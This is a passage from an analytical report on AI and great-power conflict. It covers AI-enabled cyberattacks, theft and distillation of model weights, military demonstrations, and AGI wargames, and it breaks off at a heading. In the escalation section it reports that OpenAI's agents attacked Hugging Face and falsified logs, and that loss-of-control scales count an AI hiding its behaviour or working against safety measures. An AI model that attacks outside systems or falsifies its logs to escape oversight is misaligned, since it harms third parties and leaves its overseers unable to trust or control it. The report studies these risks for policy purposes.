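The closest thing to such action was an economic measure on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Four days later Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. He linked the attacks to the race, but this doesn't show that they caused the restrictions, which followed a scandal at Nvidia and disputes within the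 administration. China threatened countermeasures, but both leaders went ahead with their summit.

Several explanations for this restraint are plausible. Uncertain attribution cannot be the whole reason, because OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The developers' being private and often domestic cannot be the whole reason either. It explains why Washington had no foreign laboratory to bomb after the Hugging Face attack, but not the response to Storm-0940, which Microsoft linked to a rival government.

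Limited harm is a better explanation because it applies to every case. The attacks cost companies money and took services offline, but none is known to have killed anyone. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects disruptive AI incidents to become a normal part of life, as accidents are in other complex systems. He cites plausible cases that could cost billions of dollars but still fall far short of a national catastrophe. If he is right, each new incident may also be less shocking than the last.

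States have also long treated cyber operations as less than war. In 2017 a Russian attack known as NotPetya spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military about eight months later, and the United States responded with sanctions. In 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after accusing it of a damaging attack, but neither dispute escalated to military force.

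An attack on a rival's laboratories would also have removed almost none of the danger that each incident revealed. Copies of ARTEX are on computers in many countries, and GTG-1002 needed only an account with an American company. To justify a strike, a government would have had to see the incident as a sign of some larger danger that a strike could still prevent.

### An attack with deaths or a clear state sponsor

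Deaths alone might not change this. In 2024 a criminal gang attacked a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death, but Britain treated the attack as a crime. NotPetya had a state sponsor, and that alone did not change this either.

An attack with both would be much harder to absorb. If a rival's AI shut down a power grid in winter and hundreds of people died, the public would probably demand a response, and American policy already allows for force. The first target might well be the unit that carried out the attack, and striking it would be retaliation rather than prevention. But if a laboratory had supplied the model, that laboratory would be an obvious second target. Iran defended its strikes on Amazon's data centres by saying that they supported enemy military activity, and other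 governments would find that defence easier to accept in such a case.

The attack could change both the evidence and the losses the government would expect from acting on it. If the attack had a probability of 0.5 when the rival was close to a decisive advantage and 0.1 when it was not, it would raise p from a prior of 0.10 to about 0.36, just below the threshold of 0.4 in the earlier example. If fighting had already begun and the extra losses from striking the laboratory had halved, the threshold would be 0.2. The government would then strike, which it would not have done on the evidence alone.

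A deadly accident would be more confusing. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, whom VOA also interviewed, distinguishes unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The victim may be unable to tell which has happened for days, while its leaders are under the most pressure to respond. She thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

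### When an incident calls for an international response

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, an alert or some help, or neither. Under these criteria, an incident needs international coordination, even without proof of harm, if AI has helped someone with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen model weights, or if a developer has lost control of its system. Other incidents usually qualify only if they are severe and spread across borders.

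The criteria were tested on ten cases. One of them, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, as GTG-1002 did, went immediately into the top category. The Hugging Face attack was not tested, but it would probably qualify as a loss of control. By this standard, governments did too little about both incidents, since their main responses were national.

Existing laws set a higher bar for reporting than the proposed criteria. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI usually requires actual harm before a company must report an incident, with one clear exception for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Some of its thresholds are as high as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A government that waited for damage on that scale would first learn of the danger during a crisis. But the proposed criteria also have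 a gap, because they accept legal exclusions for military AI. In the stress test, a case of military targeting was excluded on those grounds without further assessment. A state's use of AI against a rival's power grid might be excluded for the same reason.

*An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, proposes a separate scale for loss of control with five levels of severity. At level 3, people can still reverse what has happened. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, and the system may be hiding its behaviour or working against safety measures. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, which fits level 4, but OpenAI was able to contain them, which fits level 3, so two governments could apply the scale honestly and rate the incident differently.

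### The five tests

The public learns of cyber incidents only when someone discloses them or a reporter finds out. The Commission, for example, said nothing publicly for four weeks. The incidents have fairly precise dates, though the politically important date may be the day of disclosure. Attribution was quick when the developer had its own records, but slow or disputed when attackers used a public tool.

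The announcements about Mythos Preview and Astra were stronger evidence of future power than most of the attacks. ARTEX showed that hackers could work faster with familiar methods, while Mythos Preview did something no earlier model had done. But both announcements were about finished models, so they came too late to prevent their development. An attack by a secret model would leave more doubt about what else the attacker had, and more reason to act before finding out.

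## Theft of model weights

Hackers who break into an AI developer's network could copy its best model. A rival state could obtain in a few hours what the developer had spent years and billions of dollars building. The victim might retaliate, but the thief would have less reason to fear being left behind.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold everything the model has learned. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls them a developer's "crown jewels" because they embody its investment in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief avoids those costs, as well as the cost of the experiments that failed.

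The file containing a model's weights is small for something so valuable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, copying them all over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about six hours. If outgoing traffic were capped at a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take 26 days, and the developer's security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

The thief still needs chips to run the model. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so it could run roughly 16 times as many copies of the same model if both countries used the same share of their chips. The thief would also need software to spread the model across many machines, and engineers to adapt it to the available chips. The thief couldn't learn from the weights how the developer produced them,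 and so might not be able to build the next model.

A rival could steal the developer's methods instead, or train its own model on the outputs of the developer's model, which is called distillation.

| What the rival takes | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model, with all its abilities | Chips to run it and the methods for building its successor |
| Methods | Better training for all its own future models | Chips and time to train them |
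| Outputs | Examples that teach its model particular skills | The original model and any skills the outputs don't show |

A useful method may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory, so a cap on outgoing traffic does little to protect it. Distillation doesn't require a break-in. The rival opens accounts, asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 training examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, were enough to make much smaller models good at reasoning.

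### Confirmed thefts

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but there have been a few smaller cases. In October 2022, hackers took image-generating models from NovelAI. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Two US senators wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, but no government treated any of these cases as an international crisis.

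The public record of attempts to steal model weights may be incomplete. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that at the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead. His request suggests that even well-placed members of Congress don't have a full list of attempts.

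Companies have kept quiet about breaches before. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

### Prosecutions for stolen AI secrets

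The nearest precedent for weight theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he had copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs. Google discovered the theft only in late 2023, after he had founded an AI company in China. In 2018 the FBI arrested an Apple engineer at an airport as he was about to fly to China. He had copied files on Apple's self-driving car project, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

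The American government responded to both thefts by prosecuting the thief. A conviction for economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but the government announced no retaliation against China over Ding's theft.

A much more consequential theft had a similar result. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists closely copied for their first test. After Fuchs confessed in January 1950, Britain imprisoned him and the United States prosecuted other members of the spy ring, but the Soviet Union already had the bomb and neither government could reverse that.

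### Allegations of distillation

American accusations against Chinese developers have mostly been about distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot.

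Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House took up the issue in April, before a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing. In a memo, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions a day earlier, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026).

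The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

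Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that an executive, Huang Zhenxin, attributed its performance to original changes in its architecture. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged Washington in September to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", and that four of the companies did not immediately comment. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

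Some distillation probably took place, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it contributed to K3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is consistent with distillation, though a model can also pick up the name from text on the internet. Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, which left little time for Fable to be the main source of K3's abilities. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who also pointed to the lack of evidence. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised Moonshot for releasing the weights, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

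The September advisory appears to get a date wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated V3 several times and might have used GPT-5 for a later version, but not in the period the agencies gave. Such mistakes make it easier for the Chinese government to dismiss the whole document.

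The advisory recommended only defensive steps, such as spotting suspicious accounts and giving them subtly worse answers. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China recommended penalizing illicit extraction. So far the dispute has looked more like a trade conflict than a security crisis.

### How well developers protect their weights

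RAND's 2024 report gave developers and officials a common scale for discussing security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, the company of one of the report's authors, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. It also describes five security levels, each indicating the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget in RAND's examples |
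|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in 2026, is an attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

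Developers rarely state their security level in RAND's terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections meant to stop most criminals and insiders but not sophisticated state attacks. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, which is a goal rather than a claim to have reached that level. In a talk called *Security*, the AI security specialist Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If her estimate is still roughly right, a capable state that made theft a priority would probably succeed, so the lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

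China has had much less to protect, because its leading developers have published most of their weights. That may be changing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that the Chinese government has proposed restricting exports of "world-leading" models. A closed Chinese model that was ahead of its American rivals would be an obvious target for the kind of theft that CNAS advises Washington to prepare for.

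### The theft in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known account of how a theft might lead to retaliation. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, has built an AI called Agent-2 that triples the pace of the company's research. China's leading company, DeepCent, is falling behind, mainly because it has too few chips. In early 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights.

An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects an unusual data transfer and alerts the company, which tells the White House. The signs clearly indicate that a state was responsible. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has concentrated much of its computing at a well-protected site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

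This argument depends on the Americans discovering the theft almost immediately, being confident about who did it, and believing that the stolen model will give China a dangerous amount of power. The first two assumptions are doubtful, given how long Google took to discover what Ding had copied and how long investigators can take to attribute an intrusion. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from the AI Futures Project, also makes the theft "not subtle". A careful thief who copied the weights slowly might avoid both discovery and retaliation.

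The third assumption is stronger. Agent-2 is valuable mainly because it can help build better models, so China would gain faster research as well as a useful product. But in the scenario, the theft only narrows the gap and doesn't permanently close it, because OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, within about a month, and China's shortage of chips limits what it can do with Agent-2.

### Whether theft makes an attack more or less likely

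Theft can reduce the thief's reason to strike. Suppose China's leaders see a 45% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, just above the 40% threshold for a strike in the earlier example. If stealing the best American model halves that chance, a preventive strike is no longer worthwhile. Karl Mueller's suggestion that China might let American companies reach AGI first and steal the results relies on the same reasoning.

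A developer that catches up by stealing weights may fall behind again. Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, and a theft would close that gap immediately. Suppose automated research then lets the American developer work at twice the normal pace, while the thief, with fewer chips, works at 1.3 times the normal pace. After a year, the thief would be 8.4 months of normal progress behind. If it had not stolen the weights and had worked at the normal pace, it would be 18.5 months behind. The theft would help a great deal, but the thief may soon want to steal again because the gap would keep growing.

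If no such acceleration is under way, theft matters less because rivals catch up fairly quickly anyway. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that a new open model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Stealing Mythos might therefore have given China this capability only five months sooner.

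The victim might retaliate to punish the theft, deter another or stop the thief from using the model. However, bombing the thief's laboratory would not recover the weights, because a copy could be anywhere. The victim has the best chance of limiting the damage before the thief gets enough copies running, by sabotaging the thief's chips or cutting off supplies of new ones. In *AI 2027*, the president tries to act in this period but fails. Once enough copies are running, the shift in power has largely happened, so an attack would be more for revenge than prevention.

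Better security could therefore lead a rival government to consider sabotage more seriously. A government that expects to steal its rival's best models can tolerate falling a few months behind, but it would lose this relatively peaceful way of keeping up if the rival reached SL5. Weights still need protection, since criminals or terrorists might steal them too, and thieves can remove a model's safeguards. But the risk of sabotage means that American developers might do well to strengthen their security before they are far ahead.

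### The five tests

Theft of model weights has low visibility because copying a file leaves the original in place. Outsiders may notice nothing, and even the victim may find out months later or decide not to tell anyone. The crisis would begin when someone discovered or disclosed the theft, rather than when the weights were copied. Attribution could be quick if the police caught an insider, and slow if hackers had worked through computers in several countries.

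The theft of a model's weights is much better evidence of future power than a foreign data centre is. A government has to guess what the builder of a data centre will achieve with it, but the developer of a stolen model has already tested it and knows fairly precisely what the thief can now do. The main uncertainty is how many copies the thief can run and how soon.

The victim can do little about the stolen weights themselves, so a strike would not reduce the danger much unless it hit the thief's chips. A president who learned of the theft early and in secret might order covert sabotage without needing support from Congress or allies. If the theft became public a year later, public pressure to respond would be much stronger, but the thief would already have been running the model for months.

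## Military demonstrations

A state or company that demonstrates a capability wants others to see it, whereas the theft of a model usually comes to light by accident. A demonstration can interest a foreign army even if it does not involve weapons, and the best-documented case involved a board game.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the game of Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* notes that as late as 2014 people had expected such a victory to take another decade. Chinese censors banned websites from showing the 2017 match live.

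*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reports that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's 2016 match. The PLA usually studies other countries' wars, but in this case a game influenced its thinking about AI. Some of its strategists thought AlphaGo had shown that a machine could handle analysis as complex as war requires. According to an essay for the Hoover Institution, the Joint Staff Department, part of China's top military command, cited the victory in a commentary as proof of AI's potential in command and wargaming.

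Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, tested AlphaGo's effect using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. The test used the synthetic control method, which compares the series of interest with a combination of series that the event should not have affected, weighted to match it before the event. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the event's effect. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on AI. Patell and Guest point out that the Chinese researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, though the program was built to play Go. A company can therefore send a strategic signal that its government never intended.

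AlphaGo's effect on Chinese policy is harder to judge. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role. But China already had other reasons to invest. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) lists Chinese plans from May 2015 onwards that promoted robotics or AI, and describes how closely the PLA followed the Third Offset, the United States' strategy to restore its military lead partly through AI. *Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that ministries, provinces and large cities had announced their own AI policies before the national plan.

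American planning documents may have mattered as much as AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Kania recalls that the Obama administration's 2016 reports on AI received more attention in China than at home, because people there thought a major American strategy was coming. The match took place the same year, so anyone comparing publications before and after 2016 could easily attribute some of the reports' effect to AlphaGo. AlphaGo probably made AI a more urgent priority for China, but it was already a priority. China responded with research and spending, and there was no preventive attack.

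### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in trucks. The targets included nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely and that AI took over some of them when the signal failed. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack did not threaten its nuclear deterrent as a whole.

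American forces used AI on a larger scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that AI tools were sifting large amounts of data and finishing in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He said people made the final decisions about what to hit. The Washington Post had already reported that Maven, a targeting system that used Anthropic's Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. That report relied on unnamed sources, as did one in The Wall Street Journal that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

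Other claims of AI involvement were only suspicions. A strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 160 people, according to Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped select the target. The New York Times reported that early findings of the American investigation pointed to outdated targeting data, which could have misled a person or a program.

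There is little sign that these operations changed Russian or Chinese policy:

- **Doctrine.** Eleven days after the attack on the air bases, President Putin called for the rapid creation of a separate military branch for drones, but his defence minister had announced that plan in December 2024. *PLA Daily translation* (2026) describes a full-page article on AGI and warfare that the Chinese military's newspaper published in January 2025, before either operation.
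- **Spending.** On 5 March 2026 China announced a 7.0% rise in its defence budget, slightly smaller than the previous year's. Officials must have prepared most of it before the war in Iran.
- **Diplomacy.** A spokesman for China's defence ministry warned in March that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to a world like that of the film *The Terminator*. The later understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions might owe something to the war, but there is no public evidence that it does.

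The response may have been weak partly because outsiders could not see what AI had contributed. A foreign analyst could count the targets that American forces hit in Iran, but could not tell how many they would have hit without Claude. AlphaGo's ability was much easier to see, because anyone who knew Go could replay its moves.

### Wonder weapons

A demonstration would be far more alarming if it suggested that a state could escape nuclear retaliation. Mitre (2025), who works at RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a Cold War term for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons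 before the enemy can use them. Mitre also expects AGI to affect slower contests, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search for them.

Nuclear weapons protect even weak states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion. AI could remove this protection in three main ways.

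| Demonstration | What others would see | Why it might prevent retaliation | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crippling cyber strike | Power, communications or radar failing at a chosen moment | Leaders could not detect an attack or send launch orders | Isolated networks, paper codes, orders written in advance |
| Tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | Perhaps nothing, unless the tracker revealed their positions | An attacker could destroy them all at once | Decoys, more launchers, new hiding places |
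| Much better missile defence | Interceptors stopping a large, realistic test attack | Surviving missiles would not get through | Manoeuvring missiles, underwater drones, smuggled bombs |

The demonstrator could limit a cyber strike to one military base for one hour, to show its capability without starting a war. Fearon thinks such an attack could disable a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with missiles or overthrow the government. A state with time to think could find this somewhat reassuring, but leaders whose systems had just failed would not know whether missiles were already on the way. Britain has long prepared for a loss of contact by giving its submarine commanders sealed letters from the prime minister. Such orders make an attack on communications less useful, but they also leave an irreversible decision to people who may know very little about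 what has happened.

Tracking is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. A state could privately show a rival's leaders where their submarines had been, but the rival would then change the submarines' routes and look for the source of the leak. Evidence of research is easier to find. The essay for the Hoover Institution reports that the PLA has funded work on analysing underwater sounds with deep learning, and that a Chinese underwater glider, so far used for science, could help detect foreign submarines. Neither shows that China can follow a submarine for weeks, and an attacker would have to follow every submarine at once. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, states could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

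Missile defence needs visible tests and years of construction. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, long before the United States could have built it. Fearon notes that opponents could use hypersonic missiles, which change course in flight, or weapons that travel part of the way in orbit and arrive from unexpected directions. They could also use weapons other than missiles. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

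### Would countermeasures be enough?

A first strike has to be almost perfect to be safe. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, each with one missile, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and on average 2.5 launchers survive. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

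Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack. It would depend on thousands of steps going right the first time, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chance of success. An attacker who believed the chance of success was 95% per launcher might find out too late that it was 80%. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, also doubted that AI would end mutual assured destruction, because of the practical obstacles to finding launchers, disabling command systems and intercepting missiles. Patell and Guest cite them in arguing that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before a state could reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

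The best reply is that an attacker could combine several imperfect capabilities. If missile defences in the example also stopped 80% of the missiles that survived the first strike, each launcher would have only a 1% chance of getting a missile through. The chance that no missile arrived would then rise from 8% to about 60%. AI might also find a weakness that all the launchers shared, such as a radio that gave away their positions. The launchers' chances of survival would then no longer be independent, so the chance of destroying every launcher could be much higher than 8%.

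The defender could respond by doubling its launchers to 100, and the chance that no missile arrived would then fall to about 37%. But new launchers take years to build, while a software advance might spread through an attacker's forces in weeks. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest over a decade and weakest in the first few months after a breakthrough. It is also weaker for small nuclear forces than for large ones. Britain normally has just one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy might need to find only one submarine at sea.

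Even with a 60% chance of escaping retaliation, a first strike would be a terrible gamble, since retaliation could destroy several cities. Fearon doubts that many leaders would ever see enough advantage in a first strike to plan one, and he is probably right. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues share this concern and think it applies even if the fears are unjustified. A state that doubted its deterrent might put its missiles on higher alert or let junior officers launch them, and either step would make an accidental war more likely. Fearon concedes that some countermeasures create their own dangers. For example, missiles that accept no signals after launch are safe from hackers but can't be recalled.

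### The dilemma of showing or hiding a weapon

A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but revealing it may make it stop working. This risk is especially high for cyberweapons, because a victim who discovers how the attacker got in can close the gap. It is lower for missile defence, because knowing that an interceptor works doesn't tell an opponent how to beat it cheaply.

Suppose a state would lose 200 units in a war. A secret weapon would reduce this loss by 80, but by only 30 once the enemy had seen it and prepared. If the chance of war is 20% while the weapon stays secret, the expected loss is 24 (0.2 × 120). Demonstrating the weapon reduces the expected loss only if it lowers the chance of war below about 14%, since 0.14 × 170 is also about 24. The demonstration might instead raise the chance of war if it frightened the enemy into considering a preventive attack.

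States sometimes reveal that a capability exists without showing how it works. In August 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that were very hard for radar to detect, but the air force kept its first stealth fighter secret until 1988. An AI developer could let foreign experts choose one of their own networks and watch a model take it over, without revealing the model's methods. The experts would learn that the network was vulnerable, but they might still find the flaw by studying the network afterwards.

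Secrecy can also lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter one without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Revealing the intrusion might persuade the compromised state to back down, but it would also show that state's engineers where to look for it.

Some displays are too ambiguous to deter or alarm. According to the Hoover essay, a Chinese state-owned company flew swarms of 67, then 119, then 200 drones, and an exhibit in China's military museum depicts a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. A swarm's size is a poor guide to its military value, and observers can't tell from a video how much the drones are deciding for themselves. The essay suggests that China may also have deliberately disclosed a classified programme to develop AI-enabled submarines, to signal what it might have in future.

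AI may change how foreign leaders interpret a military demonstration. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the PLA's interest in AI systems that interpret large amounts of public information could complicate military signalling. A display meant as a limited warning might reach Chinese leaders through a computer-generated assessment that gives it a different meaning.

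A demonstration can also change how a rival judges the demonstrator's intentions. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest, three 70% estimates gave a combined chance of 34% that the United States would threaten the rival's survival. A convincing wonder weapon might raise the first two estimates to 90%, making the rival more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States is about to get one. The combined chance would then be about 57%, above the 40% threshold for a strike. If the United States could also lower the third estimate to 40% by credibly limiting how it would use the weapon, the combined chance would fall to about 32%. Patell and Guest think such promises are hard to make credible, because a state with overwhelming power would lose little by breaking them.

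### The five tests

A public test or attack is visible and has a clear date, unlike secret tracking of submarines. It is easy to identify who carried out a demonstration when they want credit. It is harder after a cyber strike, but a state that stayed anonymous would lose most of the deterrent effect it wanted.

A demonstration can be excellent evidence of future military power if outsiders can check it and it is relevant to war. Outsiders could check AlphaGo's results, but a program that played only Go was weak evidence about war. The Iran campaign was a real war, but outsiders couldn't separate AI's contribution from other factors. A missile shield that stopped a realistic attack would largely meet both conditions.

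How much time a rival has to act depends on how long the demonstrator needs to turn a working example into a deployed force. A cyberweapon may be ready for use everywhere on the day it is first demonstrated, so a preventive attack would come too late. After a missile defence test, the demonstrator might need years to build interceptors. During that time, the rival would have strong evidence of the threat, a visible construction programme to attack and a deterrent that was still intact but losing its value. Xiao's work on economic sanctions suggests that states often use their leverage just before it disappears. If the same is true of military force, a successful missile defence test would be a more dangerous trigger than a cyber strike that did far more damage. Even then, the rival would be threatening a nuclear-armed state over a danger it could also meet by building more missiles.

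## What sets off a crisis in AI wargames

No state has openly attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from gaining an advantage, so researchers have no real case of how leaders reach that decision. They can instead watch people play leaders in wargames. But most AI wargames begin with a scripted crisis, so they are better at showing how people respond to a trigger than whether steady progress would lead to one.

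### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a wargame that people play mainly by talking. Players take official roles, hear a briefing on a fictional situation and discuss what to do. The organisers then tell them what happened next, and they decide again. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this format from two others. In a decision game, players answer questions about a situation for an hour or two, and their answers usually don't affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

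In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator often decides whether a player's action works. Some games leave the decision to a separate team, called a white cell, or use a structured method that compares the resources each side has committed. Players learn from these decisions what to expect. If a facilitator thinks data centres are easy to sabotage, the first attempt will probably succeed and others may follow.

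The designers also choose the event that starts the crisis. RAND has long used a format called "The Day After", which puts players straight into an emergency. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise about an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States, and notes that RAND had already used the format to study nuclear proliferation. RAND ran the 1995 exercise six times between January and June. Revising it along the way helped the researchers refine their ideas, but meant that the six groups didn't face quite the same crisis.

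### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

RAND now uses the format for crises involving AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players debate options that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president. There are two turns, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second. The exercise takes two hours and players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

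According to Rich Girven of RAND, the team ran 52 exercises in one year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 players in a typical session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds, far more than RAND's published reports cover.

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to handle mainly with policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents instead. This is a good reason to rehearse crises, but it means the exercises assume a trigger will occur and don't test whether one would.

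### Two Moonshots

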